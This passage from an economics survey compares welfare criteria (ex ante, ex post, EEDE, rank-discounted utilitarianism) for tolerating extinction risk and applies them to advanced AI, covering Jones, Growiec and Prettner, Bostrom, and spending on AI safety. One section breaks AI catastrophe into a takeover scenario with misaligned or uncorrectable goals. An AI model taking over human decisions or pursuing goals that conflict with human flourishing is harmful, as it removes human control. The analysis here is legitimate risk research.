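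Part of this conflict is familiar from Harsanyi's theorem. Unknown preferences cause a related problem even if there is only one person to consider. In their "new puzzle", published in 2022, Fleurbaey and Zuber ask how to compare the well-being of people who differ only in how willing they are to take risks. They were thinking of sustainability, since we do not know whether later generations will care more about the environment than we do or adapt to a degraded one. They would like to accept three principles:

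- *Statewise dominance*, applied to one person's situation.
- *Pareto for one person:* the evaluator ranks a person's prospects as that person's expected utility does.
- *Irrelevance of risk attitudes without risk:* if two people rank sure outcomes in the same way and have the same sure outcome, they are equally well off.

To see why these conflict, suppose the numbers in the gamble measure well-being, and compare a sure 4 with a 2/3 chance of 9 and a 1/3 chance of 0. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of well-being is indifferent, because both options have an expected utility of 2. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, because its expected well-being is 6. But under either option, the two people have the same outcome in each state, so by the third principle they are equally well off in each state. By dominance, each option is then as good for one person as for the other.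 The gamble is therefore exactly as good as the sure 4 for the risk-neutral person too, which contradicts their preference.

The 2025 paper describes three ways out of the wider conflict, one of which is to drop ex ante Pareto and use a fair ex post rule. Under such a rule, the evaluator applies any increasing function to the EDE of each outcome and takes the expected value. The EEDE criterion uses a linear function. With non-existence scored at 0 and square roots used to equalise, the cutoff in the running gamble is still 0.527 for a linear function, but 0.333 for a square root, 0.139 for a logarithm and 0.774 for a square. If the EDE covers only people who exist, every q below 1 is acceptable whatever the function, unless the evaluator also gives weight to population size.

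Another option is to drop social expected utility and use a fair ex ante rule. The evaluator replaces each person's prospect with its certainty equivalent, then compares the certainty equivalents using an inequality-averse formula. If non-existence counts as 0, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 9(1 − q) for a risk-neutral later generation and 9(1 − q)² for one with square-root utility, so the cutoffs for q are 5/9 and 1/3 respectively. But if the certainty equivalent is calculated only over the states in which a person exists, it is 9 whatever q is. Adding up the certainty equivalents of everyone who might exist then makes every q below 1 acceptable. If the evaluator instead adds their square roots, weighting each person by the probability that they will exist, the cutoff is 1/3 whatever people's attitudes to risk.

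Certainty equivalents also violate dominance between people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives a cautious person 10 on heads and 1 on tails, and a risk-neutral person 9 on heads and 0 on tails. The cautious person is better off however the coin lands, but their certainty equivalent is only 4.33, compared with 4.5 for the risk-neutral person.

The third option is to let attitudes to risk determine how well off people are, even when there is no risk. If the evaluator gives everyone a utility of 0 at well-being 0 and 9 at well-being 9, a risk-neutral person at well-being 4 has a utility of 4. A person with square-root utility at well-being 4 has a utility of 6, because a sure 4 is as good for them as a 2/3 chance of 9 and a 1/3 chance of 0. The evaluator can then add up utilities and satisfy both social expected utility and a version of ex ante Pareto.

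| Approach | What it gives up | Cutoff if later generations are risk-neutral | Cutoff if they have square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected EDE, straight line | Ex ante Pareto | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Certainty equivalents | Social expected utility | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| Utilities based on risk attitudes | Riskless comparisons that ignore risk attitudes | 0.556 | 0.333 |

All these cutoffs depend on scoring non-existence at 0. Under the third approach, if later generations are equally likely to be cautious or risk-neutral, a life at 4 has an average utility of 5 and the cutoff is 4/9. This approach respects whatever attitudes later generations turn out to have, but it implies that two people with identical lives can be unequally well off only because one of them dislikes gambling.

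### A different person in each possible future

In *Fair intergenerational decision making*, Zuber models uncertainty about what future people will prefer as uncertainty about who they will be. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, apply this idea to all risks resolved before people are born. If a future child has an equal chance of a good life or a bad one, they count two possible people, one with each life, each with a 1/2 chance of existing. Nobody has different utilities in different states, so there are no individual prospects to average. They conclude that the dispute between ex ante and ex post fairness does not arise.

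Their rule is called probability adjusted rank-discounted critical-level generalised utilitarianism. The evaluator lines up everyone who might exist, from worst off to best off, and gives each person a space in the line equal to their probability of existing. The length of the line, ν, is the expected number of people. If x(ρ) is the utility of the person at position ρ, the value of the prospect is

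W = ∫₀^ν e^(−δρ) [u(x(ρ)) − u(c)] dρ,

where u is a continuous, increasing function and c is a critical level of at least 0. The rank-discount rate, δ, is positive, so people further up the line get less weight. Asheim and Zuber derive this formula from seven axioms. One of them implies that replacing a possible person with two others at the same utility makes no difference if the new probabilities add up to the old one. Reshuffling births therefore has no effect on the cutoff, unlike in the ex ante formula that scores absence at 0.

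To apply the rule to the running gamble, let u(x) = x, c = 0 and δ = 0.1. The safe path is a line of length 10 with everyone at 4, and its value is

W = 4(1 − e^(−1)) / 0.1 = 25.3.

Under the gamble, the present generation takes up the first unit of the line. The nine later people take up 1 − q each, so the line ends at 10 − 9q. The value is

W = [4(1 − e^(−0.1)) + 9(e^(−0.1) − e^(−0.1(10 − 9q)))] / 0.1.

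This is at least 25.3 if q is at most 0.660. At that cutoff, the expected number of people who ever live is about 4.1, compared with 10 on the safe path.

| δ | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.556 |
| 0.01 | 0.567 |
| 0.1 | 0.660 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 |
| 1 | 0.935 |

Rank-discounting makes the evaluator more tolerant of extinction because each additional person at 4 adds less value than the one before. With δ at 0.1, even infinitely many people at 4 would be worth only 40. Rank-discounting also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since people at 0.5 can never be worth more than 5 in total. A concave u has the opposite effect on the cutoff, lowering it to 0.440 if u is the square root.

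Voorhoeve would object that the rule ignores the difference between one person's two possible lives and the lives of two people. He compares two treatments for a child. One gives an equal chance of a life at 90 or 30, and the other guarantees slightly less than 60. If the same child, Chad, will be born either way, he thinks the risky treatment is better because it maximises Chad's expected utility. If the two lives would belong to different children, he thinks the safe treatment can be better. With δ at 0.1 and linear u, Asheim and Zuber's rule values the risky treatment at a sure 59.25 in both cases. Asheim and Zuber can partly answer the objection, since their utility figures may be expected utilities that include risks within a person's lifetime. Chad's risky prospect would then count as 60. The objection has little force in the running gamble, because the risk of extinction is resolved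 before later generations are born.

### Extinction as a source of discounting

Asheim and Zuber also apply their rule to a population that stays the same size until it dies out. As δ approaches 0, the rule weights each generation by its probability of existing, as a utilitarian would. When δ is higher, the weight also depends on whether later generations are better or worse off.

For example, suppose the chance of surviving each period is 90%, δ is 0.1 and the horizon is very long. A utilitarian gives the tenth generation 39% as much weight as the first. Under Asheim and Zuber's rule, the figure is 23% if utility rises over time and 65% if it falls. Rising utility therefore adds to the discount for extinction risk, while falling utility offsets part of it.

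If the first generations are better off than later ones, the rule can favour a higher risk of extinction, which Asheim and Zuber acknowledge is a stark conclusion. This is because having fewer badly off successors puts more weight on the happier people who came before. Past generations can also change the result in the running gamble. Ten of them at 1 would leave the cutoff at 0.660, because unaffected people who are the worst off don't affect the rule's ranking. If they had 6, the cutoff would be 0.958. If they had 9, the evaluator would prefer certain extinction, worth 55.3, to the safe path, worth 46.2. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to guide decisions about humanity's survival, since the nine lives that extinction would prevent are as good as the present generation's.

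### Plans that change after the risk is resolved

The rule does not satisfy social expected utility, and Asheim and Zuber accept that this makes it time-inconsistent. They consider the problem worse under risk because the evaluation depends on unrealised possibilities as well as on the past. Suppose society has taken the running gamble with q at 0.5 and can choose whether, if humanity survives, there will be nine later people with utility 9 or twelve with utility 7.5. With δ at 0.1, the twelve add more value before the risk is resolved, by 30.6 to 29.5. Once survival is certain, each later person takes up twice as much of the ranking, so those at the end get less weight. The nine then add more value, by 48.3 to 47.4, and the evaluator abandons the plan to have twelve.

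Asheim and Zuber suggest two ways to deal with this. Society could let its choices depend on what might have happened, as Epstein and Segal do with Diamond's coin. It would then need a practical way to summarise the relevant possibilities. Alternatively, society could anticipate that later evaluators will change the plan, and so choose the best option they would carry out. This avoids surprises but may lead to a worse result by the original criterion.

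Another drawback is that the rule gives no weight to risk about population size. If everyone has the same utility, only the expected number of people matters. A coin toss between ten generations and two is as good as six for certain, whereas Bommier and Zuber's catastrophe avoider would prefer the certain six. It also doesn't matter whether later people all exist or all fail to exist together. In the running gamble, a 5/9 chance that all nine later people live at 9 is as good as the certainty that five of them do and the other four never exist. The rule therefore doesn't support the view that the end of humanity is worse than the loss of the same expected number of lives.

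Asheim and Zuber suggest including people's concern for their descendants as a possible remedy. If each generation's utility increased with the size and living conditions of the next, extinction would also harm the people who live before it. In the running gamble, the present generation could then lose utility too. Because that generation is certain to exist, counting its loss would not require a view about the interests of people who may never be born.

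## The criteria applied to advanced AI

Economists who study advanced AI usually describe a risk that people alive today share with their descendants. If the technology goes well, everyone becomes much richer, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. In the running gamble, by contrast, the present generation gets 4 whatever happens.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Death has a utility of 0. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate is higher than the annual risk multiplied by

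v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

which is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 for an average American. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10.

How long this takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a cumulative risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, because the threshold falls to 5 and v is already above it.

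Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. The highest acceptable probability is then 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare if AI succeeds. The same formula gives the utilitarian cutoff in the running gamble, 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. The table shows Jones's cutoffs when growth without AI is 2% a year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
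|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.350 | 0.934 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.265 |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people in rich countries are already close to the maximum utility that consumption can provide in a year. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they add years of utility. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and changed nothing else, a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. An ex post evaluator who adds the square roots of lifetime utilities would accept only 29%.

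### Why the estimates differ so much

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk down into four probabilities: that AI becomes able to outperform humans at all economically valuable work (p₁), that it then takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that, if they do not, they go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

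p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 0.5, the total is 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate if an AI takeover raised annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, but they offer no forecast of their own. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

This figure is far lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set utility to 0 at a minimum level of consumption, which they interpret as subsistence. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

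| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.589 |
| 1.5 | 0.0028 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.078 |

The conclusion that a realistically cautious planner would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe depends heavily on an implausible assumption about subsistence. The finding that the tolerable risk falls steeply as γ rises is more robust.

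### One parameter for three attitudes

Like η in Méjean and colleagues' climate models, γ sets attitudes to both risk and inequality. It also determines how evenly society should spread consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner concede that people's willingness to shift consumption over time may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and advise caution about their results.

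Suppose AI would either raise everyone's consumption 55-fold permanently or kill everyone. With Jones's value of life, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 0.40 if γ is 1 and 0.14 if γ is 2. If γ is 2 because people dislike risk that much, the lower cutoff matches their preferences. But suppose people's own γ is 1 and a planner uses 2 out of concern for the poor. The planner then refuses risks between 0.14 and 0.40 that everyone would take, even though nobody would end up worse off than anyone else. This was Fleurbaey's objection to the ex post sum. An EEDE evaluator would keep the cutoff at 0.40 in this case.

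Growiec and Prettner suggest using Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to spreading consumption over time. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that this matters for climate policy because, if warming could leave people very poor, higher risk aversion raises the estimated harm from carbon emissions, regardless of attitudes to timing.

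Extinction is harder to fit into this framework. The standard Epstein–Zin formula evaluates an uncertain future by raising the value of each possible future to the power 1 − γ, where γ now measures only risk aversion. If extinction has a value of 0 and γ is above 1, any positive chance of extinction makes the whole future worth 0. A modeller would therefore have to decide how to score extinction, and would also need a third parameter for inequality between people. Growiec and Prettner include such a parameter in their general welfare formula but leave it out of their calculations.

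### When everyone shares the risk

No published model of AI risk appears to compare ex ante and ex post equity, so the cutoffs below are new calculations that apply the criteria to a modified version of the running gamble. Suppose each of the ten generations gets 9 if AI succeeds. If it fails, it kills the present generation and prevents the other nine from existing, and all ten count as 0. Counting a life that AI cuts short as no better than neutral undervalues the lives of people who have already lived well, but it keeps the example simple.

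Everyone now has the same expected utility, 9(1 − q), and in each state everyone has the same utility. The ex ante cutoff is still 5/9. The EEDE cutoff rises from 0.527 to 5/9 because the present generation now shares the risk. An evaluator who maximises the expected value of the lowest utility previously rejected any risk, but now accepts a risk of up to 5/9. The ex post sum requires 30(1 − q) ≥ 20, so its cutoff remains 1/3.

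The change also affects evaluators who count only people who exist. An average utilitarian accepted the original gamble at every q below 1. When AI kills the present generation too, the average after extinction falls from 4 to 0, and the average utilitarian accepts the gamble only if q is below 5/9.

This calculation still counts the people AI kills as members of the population. If the evaluator looks only at welfare from now on, extinction leaves nobody to count. A utilitarian can give an empty future a total of 0, but an average over no people is undefined, and so is an equally distributed equivalent. An evaluator who uses either measure needs at least one person in every outcome. The obvious choice is to include people who have already lived, but that brings the disagreement back.

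| Criterion | Original gamble | AI gamble | AI gamble with ten past generations at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Ex ante, square roots | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| EEDE, square roots | 0.527 | 0.556 | 0.467 |
| Expected lowest utility | 0 | 0.556 | 0 |
| Ex post sum, square roots | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Average utilitarian, existing people only | every q | 0.556 | 0.611 |
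| EDE with α(n) = √n, existing people only | 0.617 | 0.556 | 0.517 |

The past generations have 1 whether or not AI succeeds, so the population as a whole no longer shares one fate. If T is the sum of the square roots of their utilities, the EEDE cutoff is

q = (T + 25) / (3T + 45).

With a hundred past generations at 1, the cutoff falls to 0.362. The effect also depends on how many present and later generations there would be. With ten past generations but 1,000 present and later ones, the cutoff is 0.554. People who expect humanity to have a long future therefore have little reason to worry that past generations will distort an EEDE evaluation of AI.

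At the end of his paper, Jones compares the certain death of 10% of the population with a 10% chance of extinction. His utilitarian planner treats them as equivalent because each person has the same chance of dying, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse. An EEDE evaluator who considers only the people at risk ranks the certain deaths as worse. If ten people would otherwise have 9 each, the expected EDE is 7.29 when one of them is certain to end up with 0, but 8.1 when they share a 10% chance that all of them do.

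This comparison leaves out descendants. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that a selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else, whereas a family can partly protect itself against individual deaths by having children. Having children gives no protection against extinction. Someone can therefore think extinction is worse than scattered deaths because it also prevents later lives, without being averse to shared risk as such.

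### When only some people gain

AI might make some people much richer and leave others as they were, while exposing everyone to the same danger. Suppose that, after success, five of the ten people in the example have 14 and the other five stay at 4. The average is still 9, and failure still means 0 for everyone.

| After success | Plain sum | Ex ante, square roots | EEDE, square roots | Ex post sum, square roots | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
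|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have 9 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Five known people have 14, the rest 4 | 0.556 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.303 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance decides which five have 14 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.515 | 0.303 | 0.556 | 0 |

If people know in advance who will gain, the ex ante and EEDE cutoffs fall together. Five people face a risk of death with nothing to gain, so they would reject any positive q, as would an evaluator who gives absolute priority to the worst off.

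The cutoffs differ if nobody knows who will gain. Each person then has a fair chance of gaining and expects 9(1 − q), so an ex ante evaluator accepts an extinction risk of up to 5/9. An EEDE evaluator already knows that success will leave five people at 4, so the ex post cutoff under maximin is 0. Uncertainty about who will gain from AI can therefore cause a sharp disagreement between the two approaches, even though everyone shares the risk of extinction.

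Jones's model also implies that people would disagree about whether to take the risk. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, but 13 years to someone who consumes twice as much. Poorer people would therefore accept more risk for the same percentage gain. If AI mainly benefits people who are already rich, the people who would have been most willing to take the risk gain the least.

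The people who decide may not follow any of these criteria. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and these people may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition leaves them no choice. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the potential market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

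### Extinction after several rich generations

An AI that seems safe at first could cause extinction much later. Suppose it gives everyone 9, but with probability q humanity dies out after the fourth of the ten generations.

| Criterion | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.926 |
| Ex ante, square roots | 0.802 |
| EEDE, square roots | 0.661 |
| Ex post sum, square roots | 0.556 |
| Maximin, ex ante or ex post | 0.556 |

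All the cutoffs except those for maximin are higher than when extinction comes at once, because four generations are sure to benefit. The criteria that gave the same cutoff when everyone shared one fate now give different ones. The utilitarian lets the early generations' gains make up for the later ones' losses. The ex ante evaluator is more cautious because the later generations have worse prospects, and the EEDE evaluator is more cautious still because extinction would leave six generations at 0 while four have 9.

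If five generations were sure to have 9 before extinction, a utilitarian would prefer certain extinction to the safe path, because the total would be 45 rather than 40. Extinction would not rank above the safe path under any of the egalitarian criteria in the table. An average utilitarian who counts only people who exist would prefer certain extinction after even one generation at 9, because that generation's average is higher than the safe path's 4.

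Growiec and Prettner's planner also accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after an AI takeover, when γ is 1.5. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date makes up only 0.28% of the discounted value of a constant future, which matches the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept. Discounting also explains why the planner tolerates a higher chance, about 1.2%, of extinction after 50 years. These results therefore depend on giving people less weight because they live later, which is a separate question from how society should treat equality or risk. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no temporary gain could justify certain extinction.

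### What people would pay for their own safety

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption society should give up to make AI safe. If success brings 30% annual growth and γ is 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The share is this large because consumption would grow eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice only delays each level of consumption by that long. The 87.5% figure is the most the planner would give up for complete safety, not an estimate of how much governments should spend on research that might fail.

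*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes into account how effectively spending reduces the risk. In its main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises this to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions and no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, the best policy is to spend nothing because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

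In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley appeal to the same self-interest to argue for more US spending to reduce the risks of AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They estimate that a set of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and with a 7% annual discount rate, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

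Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think that second argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would not accept. Their argument also avoids the problem of scoring non-existence, because it applies ex ante Pareto to people who already exist. If a precaution costs each of them less than they would pay for the extra safety, it raises everyone's expected utility. An EEDE evaluator has little reason to object when these people share the danger and the costs.

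The argument protects later generations only as far as their interests match those of people alive today. In the original gamble, the present generation has nothing at stake, so it would sacrifice nothing to prevent extinction. Interests can also diverge when AI threatens everyone. Suppose success gives the present generation 9 but each later generation only 5, and failure gives everyone 0. Out of self-interest, the present generation would accept a risk of up to 0.556, but each later generation would accept only up to 0.2. Taking all ten generations into account, a utilitarian would accept up to 0.259 and an EEDE evaluator up to 0.252.

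Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only people who already exist, but reaches a less cautious conclusion. He compares developing AI that far exceeds human abilities to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. When he gives priority to the worse off, he favours developing it sooner. This fits the earlier two-generation examples, in which concern for equality could favour a gamble if caution placed a heavy burden on people who were already badly off.

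An evaluator can sometimes choose a policy without settling these disagreements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. It reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of the services customers receive, so the model needs no exchange rate between them. In one scenario, based on judgments by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If safety research is productive enough, doing it first reduces this to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

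If success at full speed would give everyone 9 and failure 0, a utilitarian would prefer the slower path as long as success still gave everyone more than 2.45. The threshold is 0.66 for someone who uses the ex post sum of square roots. Both would accept a delay that reduced people's potential gains by far more than 13%. The larger uncertainty in Gan's model is how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.
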